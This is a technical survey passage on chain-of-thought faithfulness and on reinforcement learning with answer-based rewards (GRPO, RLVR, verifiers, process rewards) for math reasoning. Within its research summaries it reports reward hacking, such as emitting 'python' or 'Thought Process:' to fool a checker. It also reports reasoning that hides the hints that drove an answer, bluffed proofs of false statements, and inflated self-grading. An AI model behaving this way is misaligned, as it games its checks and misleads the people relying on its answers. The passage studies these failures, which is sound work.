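Even a sound solution may not show how the model found its answer. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer, which is different from a formal statement being faithful to the original. In 2017, Ling and colleagues claimed an advantage here because their program wrote the rationale first and derived the answer from it, whereas most earlier systems wrote plausible explanations for decisions they had already made. Wei and colleagues were more cautious and left open whether a network that writes such steps is actually "reasoning".

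Researchers can test faithfulness by influencing a model's answer and checking whether its written steps mention the influence. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) recounts an experiment in which reordering the options of multiple-choice questions cut accuracy by up to 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the order and justified whichever option the model had picked. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), Turpin and colleagues in 2023 and Chen and colleagues in 2025 found that models frequently follow a hint in the prompt without mentioning it. STaR's extra step trains a model on text with the same omission, since the hint led to the solution but doesn't appear in it.

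Another approach is to alter the written steps and see whether the answer changes. If someone changes the 96 in the cookie solution to 80 and lets the model continue, a model that relies on the text should now answer 5. If it still answers 6, it got the number some other way. Similar tests by Lanham and colleagues in 2023 and Paul and colleagues in 2024 suggested that the written steps may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, especially in larger models. Minerva's solutions raised the same doubt, because when one contained a small slip but ended correctly, Lewkowycz and colleagues couldn't tell whether a second slip had cancelled the first or the model had ignored it.

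More recent results suggest that how faithful written reasoning is depends on the problem. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites two studies from 2025, by Emmons and colleagues and by Von Arx, which found that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. It also cites work by Boppana and colleagues in 2026 showing that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. These findings are compatible, because a model doesn't need the steps it writes if it can solve the problem without them, but it probably does need them for a long calculation. If so, the written steps should be most informative on hard mathematics, though even there they may leave out something that influenced the answer.

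In mathematics, an argument can be valid whether or not the model used it to reach its answer. Mathematicians don't reject a proof because its author guessed the theorem first. Similarly, *C2-Faith* (2026), a test of how well models assess written reasoning, instructs judges to check whether each step follows logically from the steps before it, regardless of how the model arrived at it.

The reply holds for a single solution, because a reader can check everything the argument depends on. It is a weaker reason to trust the model on the next problem, because whatever actually produced the answer may fail there. It also cannot justify an invalid argument. The lines Minerva wrote for the sine problem are false, even if it had learned the identity that makes its answer correct.

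## Does rewarding the right answer teach sound reasoning?

STaR trained the model only on attempts that reached the right answer. An outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is right, lets training use the failed attempts too. Researchers first used this signal to train a second model to predict whether a solution is correct, and later to reward the solving model directly.

### Learned answer verifiers

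Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, trace the first approach to the verifier that Cobbe and colleagues built for GSM8K and to work by Uesato and colleagues. Researchers now call such a verifier an outcome reward model. It reads a problem and a solution and outputs a number $r$ between 0 and 1, its estimate of the chance that the solution is correct. Each training solution has a label $y$, which is 1 if the final answer matches the key and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the verifier to reduce

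$$-\bigl[\,y\log r+(1-y)\log(1-r)\,\bigr],$$

which is small when $r$ is close to the label.

Suppose the verifier correctly gives a low score of 0.2 to the solution that crosses out the sixes in 16/64, since that step is invalid. The answer matches the key, so the label is 1 and the penalty is 1.61. With a score of 0.9, the penalty would have been only 0.11. Training therefore pushes the verifier to give the invalid cancellation a high score. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledged that some solutions with flawed reasoning would count as correct in their data.

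The verifier can still learn something about reasoning, because bad reasoning usually leads to a wrong answer. Cobbe and colleagues trained theirs to predict the outcome after every token of a solution. This version learned more slowly than one that predicted only at the end, but it eventually performed better, perhaps because it had to judge the reasoning along the way and couldn't just memorise answers. With too few training problems, the verifier didn't help.

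The verifier may not have checked the solutions closely. A large solver with a small verifier did much better than a small solver with a large verifier, so the team suspected that the verifier often relied on "relatively coarse heuristics".

These results were exciting at the time. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* reports that OpenAI's system scored 55% on a test where children aged nine to twelve scored 60%. By 2023, OpenAI's best model could solve the problems easily.

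### Rewarding the answer directly

RLVR does without the second model. A program extracts the final answer from an attempt, usually from a box that the instructions tell the model to put it in, and compares it with the key. Duo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeRLVR*, write the reward as

$$r=\mathbb{I}\bigl(a(z)=a^*(x)\bigr),$$

where $a(z)$ is the answer extracted from solution $z$ and $a^*(x)$ is the key's answer to problem $x$. The symbol $\mathbb{I}$ stands for 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't.

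A right answer means more on a hard problem than on an easy one. GRPO accounts for this by having the model make several attempts at the same problem and comparing their rewards. If the rewards of $G$ attempts have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, attempt $i$, with reward $r_i$, receives the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433, so each correct attempt gets $(1-0.25)/0.433$, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets $(0-0.25)/0.433$, or about −0.58. If six attempts had been correct, each correct one would have gotten only about +0.58, and each wrong one about −1.73. The model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt gets the same reward.

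Training then changes the model to increase the following quantity, which Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) set out in *DeepSeek-R1*:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\bigl(\rho_iA_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\bigr)-\beta D.$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the attempt's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. The total increases when a good attempt becomes more probable or a bad one becomes less probable. The "clip" limits how much the total can gain from changing any one attempt's probability. The last term penalises the model for moving too far from a reference copy of itself, where $D$ measures the distance and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty.

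The probability of an attempt is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the same advantage applies to every token. If one of the two correct attempts reached 1/4 by crossing out the sixes, that step receives the same +1.73 as the sound steps in the other attempt. An attempt with five good steps and a slip in the sixth receives −0.58 on every step. PPO, the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies, also trains a network to estimate the expected reward partway through an attempt, so credit can vary from token to token. GRPO drops this network to save computation.

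Much of this misplaced credit should average out over many problems. In a varied training set, crossing out digits would appear mainly in failed attempts, so training would make it less likely. But averaging can't remove an error that always leads to the right answer, such as Minerva's false step with the sines.

GRPO also gives each correct attempt more credit when successes are rarer. If a share $p$ of the attempts is correct, each correct one receives $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. A single success among sixteen attempts gets +3.87, more than twice as much as in the example above. Faulty reasoning was more common among Minerva's rare right answers than among its other right answers. If newer models behave similarly, GRPO gives the most credit to the right answers that are most likely to rest on faulty reasoning.

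### What answer rewards achieved

Guo and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek tested the method on a large scale. They started with a model that had learned only to predict text and trained it by reinforcement learning alone, without first having it imitate worked solutions. The model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per training step, or about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps. For mathematics, the reward depended on whether the final answer was right and whether the model had put its reasoning between the required tags.

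The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved during training from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Taking the most common answer from 16 attempts raised the score to 86.7%. Its solutions also grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. At one point its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly.

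Nobody programmed these habits, but the model may have picked them up from its original training text. Guo and colleagues note that this text contained a lot of mathematics and code, along with web pages of answers written by OpenAI's models. They think this gave the model enough plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to pick out the good ones.

The reward also didn't depend on whether the reasoning was readable. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to follow and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the final model, DeepSeek-R1, the team added thousands of examples of more readable reasoning, further rounds of training and a reward for keeping to one language. The language reward slightly reduced performance, but DeepSeek-R1 still scored 79.8% on the AIME.

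Duo and colleagues are less impressed by long solutions in which the model repeatedly reconsiders its work, and argue that rewarding only the answer encourages aimless trial and error. In their main experiment, ordinary RLVR raised average accuracy on five sets of math problems from 74.0% to 76.1%, while the average output grew from 22,600 tokens to 23,400. Most of the length was therefore present before RLVR began. When they spent the first part of training on having the model judge whether solutions were correct, it reached 79.8% with an average output of 14,800 tokens.

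That shows a model can reach right answers with much less writing, but not that its reasoning became sounder, because the judging stage used the same answer key. A model that accepted the cancelled sixes would have been rewarded there too.

Final answers on many competitions now reveal little about the best models. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes MathArena, a platform that tests models on recent mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 97% on both the 2026 AIME and the February 2026 Harvard–MIT tournament. Even on Apex, a set of 12 problems that no model tested in August 2025 solved, the best score had reached 80%.

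### Grading the whole proof

A high score on final answers doesn't mean that a model can justify them. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Proof or Bluff?* by giving 11 models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which require full proofs. Each model tried every problem four times. Four experts with olympiad experience graded the solutions, with two of them scoring each one out of seven.

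The best model, a May 2025 update of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42, or 30%. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 10.3, o3 9.1 and o4-mini 8.0. The other seven models scored 2.0 or less. One of them, the original DeepSeek-R1, scored about 5%, compared with 79.8% on the AIME.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because USAMO problems are also much harder. American students have to do well on the AIME to qualify. A model may fail to find an argument at all, which is different from finding one and justifying it badly. The graders therefore recorded the first serious error in each solution, sorting the errors into four types:

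- Faulty logic, including unjustified leaps, was the most common. Claude 3.7, for example, proved a claim for one index and continued as though it held for all of them.
- Some solutions relied on assumptions that were unproven or false.
- Others took an approach that could never work. A model often repeated the same wrong approach in all four attempts.
- Mistakes in algebra and arithmetic were generally less of a problem, though the original DeepSeek-R1 made more of them than the others.

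The models were fairly good at calculation and much worse at justifying what they wrote. Rewarding correct answers would encourage some of their bad habits. For example, they often noticed a pattern in small cases and asserted that it always held. If you put points on a circle and join every pair, the lines divide the circle into at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions for one to five points. A model that guesses that the number doubles with each new point will earn full reward on a question about five points, even though the rule fails at six, where the maximum is 31.

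Models also tended to box an answer when the problem didn't call for one. One problem asked for every positive integer $k$ that makes a certain expression a whole number. A model called QwQ correctly worked out that these are the even numbers, but then boxed only the number 2. Petrov and colleagues attribute this habit to training that bases the reward on the boxed answer. This is plausible, but they didn't compare models trained with and without such rewards.

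The models also almost always claimed to have solved the problem, whereas human contestants usually know when they haven't. The reward may be partly responsible here too. Admitting failure earns zero, the same as a confident wrong answer, so a model loses nothing by guessing.

### A year later

Petrov and colleagues suggested that methods such as GRPO might not be enough to teach rigorous proof. Since then, the best models have become very good at this kind of test. For the 2026 USAMO, MathArena used a panel of models to grade the proofs, and people then reviewed every solution. These are some of the results in *Beyond Benchmarks*:

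| Model | Final-answer competitions | USAMO 2026 proofs | Declining to prove false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 98.2% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 95.2% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85.8% | 74.4% | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 76.1% | 60.7% | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 47.0% | 4.5% |

Language models can learn to write rigorous olympiad proofs, but these scores don't show whether they learned this from being rewarded for correct answers. By late 2025, some developers were also training models to grade proofs. A DeepSeek model used a procedure from one such project, DeepSeekMath-V2, to score 86% on the 2025 Putnam, an undergraduate competition.

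The table suggests that getting answers right and writing proofs are partly separate skills. Claude Opus 4.6 was only 4 points behind GPT-5.4 on final answers but 48 points behind on proofs, a gap worth nearly three of the six problems. Gemini was ahead of GPT-5.4 on answers but well behind on proofs. *Beyond Benchmarks* warns that such small contests can't rank models reliably, so the exact gaps shouldn't be taken too seriously.

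The last column comes from BrokenArXiv, a set of 87 statements based on the abstracts of recent research papers. The MathArena team altered each statement to make it false and then asked models to prove it. A model passes if it identifies the statement as false or reports that it can't find a proof. GPT-5.4, which wrote nearly perfect olympiad proofs, claimed to prove 62% of the false statements. An olympiad wouldn't expose this weakness, because the statements contestants are asked to prove are true. Checking against an answer key doesn't expose it either, because every problem in the key has an answer.

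Some tests now penalise bluffing. In October 2026, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, began subtracting points for incorrect answers to give systems a reason to leave problems unanswered. Expert reviewers judged that GPT-6 Astra had solved 7 of First Proof's 10 problems correctly, though only 4 of the 10 solutions cited earlier work adequately. In the 2025 USAMO test, all four of Gemini 2.5 Pro's attempts at the last problem cited works that the graders couldn't find.

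On this evidence, rewarding right answers teaches reasoning that reaches them, and on varied problems much of that reasoning will be sound. But these rewards provide little incentive for a model to fill a gap that doesn't affect the answer, or to report that it is stuck.

### When the answer checker is wrong

Even whether an answer counts as right depends on the checker. If the key has 1/2 and the model writes 0.5, a program that only compares text will reject the answer. A better program treats the two as equal, but it still has to find the answer in the model's output. In QwQ's case, it would have found only the 2 in the box, although the correct answer was in the text above the box.

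GRPO penalizes a correct attempt if the checker rejects it. Suppose two of eight attempts are correct, but the checker rejects one of them for its format. The accepted attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, while the rejected one gets −0.38, the same as the six incorrect attempts.

A language model can recognise many more ways of writing the same answer, but it can also accept wrong answers, as the judges in Iyengar's tests often did. Judging whole proofs is harder still. Petrov and colleagues gave three models a grading scheme and a correct solution for each USAMO problem, then had them grade the proofs. Human graders had given o3-mini's solutions an average of 0.9 points out of 42, but o3-mini gave them 19.5.

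Model graders had improved a lot by 2026, but unevenly. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.4's grades on that year's USAMO almost matched the human grades. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave its own solutions 85.7%, compared with 74.4% from human graders, and Claude Opus 4.6 gave its own 58.9%, compared with 47.0%.

When training DeepSeek-R1, Guo and colleagues avoided learned reward models for mathematics because they had found such models vulnerable to reward hacking, in which the solver raises its score without doing the task better. They did use learned reward models to judge general helpfulness, which has no answer key, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps.

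A checker that works well at the start of training may also become less accurate as the solver changes. Liu and colleagues report that most reward models generalise poorly and that their accuracy can drop sharply when the subject, difficulty or reasoning format changes. Reinforcement learning can change how a model writes, as it did with R1-Zero, so the checker may be scoring solutions quite unlike those it was trained on.

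The answer key may itself be wrong. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of GSM8K's problems had serious errors after extensive quality control. They also cite a finding that about 30% of MathQA, the collection with solutions written as programs, contained inconsistencies. If the key were wrong for 2% of the 113,000 problems that Duo and colleagues trained on from open sources, that would be 2,260 problems. Wrong keys also distort test scores. One wrong key among the AIME's 30 problems would lower a perfect solver's score by 3.3 percentage points, slightly more than the gap between GPT-5.5's score and a perfect score in 2026.

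When an answer key is wrong, the damage to training depends on whether the model ever produces the same wrong answer. If it never does, all eight attempts are marked wrong and the model learns nothing from the problem. But if seven attempts reach the true answer and one makes the same mistake as the key, the mistaken attempt gets +2.65 and each correct one gets −0.38. The most harmful errors in a key are therefore likely to be common mistakes, which the model sometimes makes too.

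## When does a reward stop teaching?

An accurate reward can still teach a model nothing. Under GRPO, this happens whenever all the attempts at a problem fail or all succeed, because every advantage is then zero. Only the penalty for moving away from the reference copy still acts on the model, and some trainers leave that out.

### All right or all wrong

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, work out how often this happens. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, a group of $G$ attempts contains at least one success and one failure with probability

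$$1-(1-p)^G-p^G.$$

When the model succeeds half the time, over 99% of groups of eight attempts contain both successes and failures. At a success rate of 1%, 92% of these groups contain no success. Groups of 64 reduce that share to 53% but require eight times as many attempts.

The model also learns little from a reward when a problem is too easy, and training makes problems easier for it. Cai and colleagues tracked 1,948 training problems while they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. At the start, the model solved 141 of them on its first attempt in all three test runs. After one round of training it solved 1,070 that way, so it had little left to learn from more than half of the problems.

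Making more attempts at each problem can help a model learn from hard problems, but not reliably, even when the extra compute is available. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* with a four-billion-parameter model that averaged 40.2% on five sets of math problems before training. GRPO raised the average to 45.4% with 8 attempts per problem, 47.0% with 16 and 48.7% with 32, but only to 45.1% with 64.

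Another remedy, dynamic sampling, drops every group whose attempts all earned the same reward. This keeps such groups from taking up room in the training batch, but the model still learns nothing from problems it never solves.

Hints can help with those problems. Lee and colleagues had another model suggest methods for each problem, such as "generating functions" or "Pythagorean theorem", and gave different attempts different suggestions. Nobody checked whether the suggestions were good. About half the attempts got no hint, and an extra term in the training objective taught the model to produce the successful solutions without hints. With 8 attempts per problem, the average was 48.9%, about the same as plain GRPO with 32, using a fifth of the tokens. Hints drawn at random worked better than the hints ranked best, which suggests that variety mattered more than quality.

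Other methods give the model more help. Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, put worked examples in half the prompts at the start of training and gradually removed them. On a puzzle that asks for four numbers to be combined to make 24, this gave a three-billion-parameter model a success rate of 60.7%, compared with 48.0% under plain GRPO. With a different training algorithm, the examples lowered performance on two of five kinds of puzzle. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolution Reasoner*, show the model the right answer, keep the reasoning that arrives at it, and train the model to reason that way unaided. They report gains in science, tool use and logic, but didn't test mathematics. The method resembles STaR's extra step and has the same weakness, since a model that has been shown the answer can reach it by invalid reasoning,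 such as crossing out the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4.

A trainer can also choose problems by difficulty. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, describe experiments by Zhang and colleagues (2025) in which RLVR helped most on problems just beyond what the model could already do, its "edge of competence". Training on easier or harder problems led to early plateaus.

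Trainers mostly use problems of mixed difficulty, and Huang and colleagues offer a theory of why this works. Their simplified model carries out a chain of operations and earns a reward only for the final result. It gets almost no signal to learn from if all the chains are long. When the lengths vary, learning the short chains makes slightly longer ones solvable, and the model can work up from there. If the gaps between lengths are too large, progress stops for a long time before it resumes. The researchers saw the same pattern when training models to multiply numbers with more and more digits. The theory also shows that imitation can work where rewards fail, because a worked solution supervises every step of the chain. Reward alone is therefore a poor way to learn a long proof when the training set has no easier, related problems.

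### Does training add new abilities?

GRPO only makes the model's own attempts more or less probable, so perhaps it can't teach a model to solve anything it couldn't already solve. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing the pass@k of RLVR-trained models with that of their base models, allowing each up to hundreds of attempts per problem.

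Many attempts can reveal abilities that a single attempt may not show. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a $1-0.99^{256}$, or 92%, chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries. Suppose a base model solves one problem 40% of the time and another 1% of the time. It averages about 20% with one try per problem (pass@1) and 96% with 256 tries (pass@256). If training raises the first success rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero, pass@1 more than doubles to 45%, but pass@256 falls to 50%.

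Yue and colleagues found this pattern on every math benchmark they tried. The trained models solved more problems when given few attempts, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On a set of problems released with Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. In another run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while pass@256 fell. The base model could solve nearly every problem the trained model could. The trained model's solutions to two competition problems also looked like ones the base model already tended to write, judging by the probabilities the base model assigned to them.

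Some correct answers could be lucky guesses. A model that picked AIME answers uniformly at random would be right at least once in 256 attempts on 23% of the problems. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On the 2024 AIME, the base model had one for 5 of 6, leaving out an ambiguous case, and the trained model for 4 of 6. The samples are small, but they don't suggest that the base models beat the trained ones by guessing.

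Imitation did add something. A model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts.

*ProRL* (2025) is more hopeful about reinforcement learning. Cai and colleagues summarise it as finding that longer, carefully controlled training can widen the range of problems a model can solve. Yue and colleagues had left this possibility open. When they raised the number of attempts per training problem from 8 to 32, pass@k improved slightly, though the base model still scored higher in the end.

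Cai and colleagues' method combines several of the remedies for groups with no contrast. They sample each training problem 256 times to find the ones at or just past the limit of what the model can do. A stronger model writes solutions to 20 to 43 of these, the model being trained imitates them, and GRPO then trains it on problems of suitable difficulty. After three rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 percentage points higher than for the base models, across five models and three benchmarks, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Of 538 cases in which a base model had failed all 256 attempts, 226 became solvable, but 38 previously solvable cases no longer were.

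This doesn't refute Yue and colleagues, because the model also learned from a teacher, and they had already found that a teacher's solutions can add abilities. Cai and colleagues compare their method with the base models and with ordinary RLVR, but not with imitating the teacher's solutions alone, so reinforcement learning's contribution is unknown.

Some of their scores are also strange. One base model had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, yet it solved none of the 2024 AIME problems on its first attempt and only 16.7% in 256 attempts. The test may have cut its solutions short, for example through a tight length limit. If so, part of the gain could come from learning to finish sooner. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the reported pass@256 scores imply that 53 problems were unsolved at the start, but the paper counts 86.

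The results for ordinary RLVR may be more interesting, because they differ so much between models. On the 2025 AIME, RLVR raised the pass@256 of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B from 12.2% to 36.7%. On the 2024 AIME, it lowered the pass@256 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 53.3% to 36.7%. The claims that RLVR never extends a model's range and that it normally does both look too strong.

Pass@k can't settle what counts as a new ability. Cai and colleagues calculate that a model that fails 256 times in a row could still have a success rate of about 1.2% per attempt. At a rate of 0.1%, it would fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time, so training that raised the rate from 0.1% to 5% would seem to have created an ability from nothing. Yue and colleagues point out that even typing tokens at random would produce a correct solution, given an astronomical number of attempts. Pass@k measures how many problems a model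 can solve within a given number of attempts, so it would miss a new method the model learned for a problem it could already solve.

Pass@k also doesn't account for picking out the right attempt, which is hard when the attempts are proofs. Raising a success rate from 1% to 90% may not improve pass@256, but it nearly removes the need for a very good verifier.

### Gains from meaningless rewards

If RLVR mostly brings out what a model can already do, the reward may not need to be correct. *Spurious Rewards* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a subset of the MATH benchmark, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points with true rewards. Llama and OLMo2, two other families of open models, improved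 little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely vanished on the 2025 AIME.

Random rewards shouldn't favour any kind of solution in the long run, so the gain needs explaining. *Spurious Rewards* suggests that GRPO's clipping may amplify habits the model already has. For Qwen, the useful habit was reasoning in computer code.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and found that random rewards, and even rewards for wrong answers, helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B but not Llama. It attributes this to contamination, meaning that the Qwen model had seen the test problems before. According to Gupta and Joshi, when given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model could fill in the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama, and on a clean benchmark only correct rewards gave stable gains. The test's format also probably made the Qwen model's starting score too low,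 so some of the improvement may just be the model getting used to that format.

Contamination may not be the full explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that its training data doesn't overlap with Qwen's, and that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how varied the model's output is. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) replaced the training problems with random tokens. The result depended sharply on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a math problem, even though the rewards were random in both cases. The paper attributes this to the instruction drawing out useful behaviour, which some of the random updates happen to reinforce. The same pattern appeared in OLMo-2, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

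The cause is still in dispute, but it is clear that a higher score after RLVR doesn't show that the model learned anything from the reward. Gupta and Joshi recommend that researchers also train with random rewards for comparison, use more than one family of models, and test on problems newer than the model. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model.

### Noise and loopholes

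Most real rewards fall somewhere between exact and random. Suppose a verifier passes a share $\tau$ of correct attempts and a share $f$ of wrong ones, and its errors are otherwise random. A correct attempt then earns $\tau$ on average and a wrong one earns $f$. GRPO subtracts the group's mean from both, so the gap between them remains $\tau-f$. As long as this gap is positive, training should still go in the right direction, but more slowly. If the gap is zero, the model learns nothing from the reward, and if it is negative, training favors wrong attempts.

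Training tolerates verifier errors much better than selection does. If a verifier passes 95% of correct proofs and 10% of wrong ones, the gap between those rates is 0.85 however rare correct proofs are. Training on its verdicts therefore favours correct proofs even when most of the proofs it accepts are wrong.

Experiments partly support this. Gupta and Joshi report that Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions, which leaves a gap of just 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%. Researchers disagree about which error does more harm when both are random. Rad and colleagues found false accepts worse in programming, while *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment on GSM8K in which false rejects did more damage.

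Checker errors that follow a pattern are different, because the model can learn the pattern. Egashira and colleagues trained a model on arithmetic with a checker that accepted any response containing the word "python". The model solved 0.6% of problems, compared with 85.6% when trained with a correct checker. An attempt containing the word always earns a reward, so it gets a positive advantage in any group with mixed rewards, and the word becomes more common. Training can reinforce the word only if the model already produces it occasionally. The word must also earn the reward reliably, and the model didn't exploit a loophole that worked only half the time.

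Such loopholes can arise without anyone planting them. When Zhao and colleagues used a language model as the judge, 94% of the trained model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted as a correct solution.

Ordinary answer checkers are safer in this respect, because they mostly err by rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected format. Wrong answer keys do more damage, especially when they match the model's own mistakes. When Zhu and colleagues built such keys, accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points with 10% of the answers wrong and by 9.8 points with all of them wrong.

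In these experiments the true reward was whether the answer was right, since nobody could compute whether the reasoning was. Arunkumar and colleagues found a task where a program can check the reasoning. Their models explain the decisions of access policies, which are lists of rules that allow or block a request based on ten features, such as the user's role. Only 124,416 requests are possible, so a program can list every minimal set of features that settles a decision and score a model's stated reasons exactly. The team trained a small model on various flawed rewards and tracked this exact score during training.

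One of those rewards checked only whether the decision was right. The model got nearly every decision right from the start, so all the attempts in a group usually earned the same reward, and 137 of the 150 training steps gave no signal. In a replication on different software, 113 of 150 steps gave none. The score for the model's reasons went from 0.731 to 0.714, a change within the margin of error. Training on the exact score raised it to 0.871.

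Another reward checked whether the stated reasons were enough to settle the decision, but not whether they were all relevant. The model learned to pad its reasons, and in one late example it cited eight features where three would do. The flawed reward rose to 0.940 while the exact score fell to 0.667. Rewards that were too generous did more harm than rewards that were too strict. The replication found the same pattern, but not the same amount of harm.

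These results come from access policies rather than mathematics, and from models with at most four billion parameters. Still, RLVR for mathematics usually checks only final answers, much like the reward that checked only decisions. Once a model reliably answers a set of problems correctly, checking those answers can't improve the reasoning behind them, whether it is good or bad.

### Where do new problems come from?

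A trainer then needs harder problems, with answers that are actually right. Fewer people can supply those as the models improve.

Programs can generate some kinds of problem without limit. One such program generated Agashe and colleagues' puzzles and supplied or checked the answers. The multiplication problems in Huang and colleagues' experiments are just as easy to produce, and adding a digit makes them slightly harder. But somebody has to write the program, and it produces only the kinds of problem its programmer thought of, as was true of the templates of 2014.

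In self-play, one copy of a model writes problems for another to solve. Under Cai and colleagues' formula, problems are most useful when the solver gets them right about half the time, so the trainer might reward the problem-writing copy for hitting that rate. But bad problems can hit it too. If the question is how many ways there are to divide 24 cookies among three friends, some attempts will treat the cookies as identical and others won't. The solver will seem to be at the limit of its ability only because the problem is ambiguous. Self-play also doesn't settle where the right answer comes from.

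The model can supply its own answer key by majority vote, as in self-consistency, using its most common answer to each problem. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, only 37% of the majority answers were right at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were correct. When the majority answer was wrong, most wrong attempts didn't match it, so they correctly earned no reward. Training this way raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the 2024 AIME from 12.9% to 40.2%, though contamination may have inflated that gain.

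The 92% is less reassuring than it looks because most rewards can be correct while training still reinforces a wrong answer. Suppose two of eight attempts at Beth's cookie problem give the wrong answer 3, and the other six each give a different wrong answer. The answer 3 wins the vote and becomes the answer key. Six of the eight rewards are then correct, because those six wrong answers receive nothing, but training makes only 3 more probable.

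*Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sampled 64 answers to each problem to see which ones lead to false rewards. Very common answers were generally right and rare ones mostly wrong. Answers of middling frequency could be either and were a major source of false rewards, so the paper recommends using them as little as possible.

The method tends to break down with longer training on larger collections. The easiest way to agree with the majority is to give the same answer every time, right or wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which reward accuracy fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the reward kept rising. In another, the share of correct attempts fell from 44% to 2.4%. Once every attempt gives the same answer, all attempts earn the same reward and the advantages are zero again.

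Averages can hide the early stages of this. Across three models in one study, 21.6% of problems went from solved to unsolved and only 0.7% went the other way, yet pass@1 stayed flat or rose.

A modest amount of outside checking prevents much of the damage. In one experiment, a program translated the majority answer into Lean and gave a reward only if it could prove the result. About 15% of the answers it accepted were still wrong. Even so, one model trained this way averaged 35.4% on nine benchmarks, compared with 35.6% when trained using true answers. Another team obtained correct answers for a fifth of the problems. This prevented a collapse when the team chose those problems deliberately, but not when it picked them at random.

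## Is it better to judge each step?

One pupil simplifies 16/64 by dividing the top and bottom by 16, and another crosses out the sixes. Both get 1/4, so an answer check rewards them equally. A process reward model (PRM), which scores every step of a solution, could reward the division and penalise the crossing out. It could also make better use of failed attempts by directing the penalty at the mistake, whereas GRPO penalises every step equally.

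### What counts as a good step

A program usually splits a solution at its line breaks. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024) trained the model that wrote their solutions to put each step on a new line. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected solutions from twelve models and found that some broke their text into fragments that made no sense alone, while others packed several inferences into one paragraph, so they had another model redo the breaks. Step size matters because a label on a long paragraph doesn't show which line is wrong.

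Annotators then label the steps, following instructions that differ between projects. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked annotators to find the first "major mistake", meaning a step that states something incorrect or that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. Lightman and colleagues used three labels: positive for a correct and reasonable step, negative for an incorrect or unreasonable one, and neutral for doubtful cases, such as a technically valid but poor suggestion. Under the rubric in *VersaPRM* (2025), a logical step can be good even if it leads in the wrong direction, but a step that takes extensive effort to check is bad.

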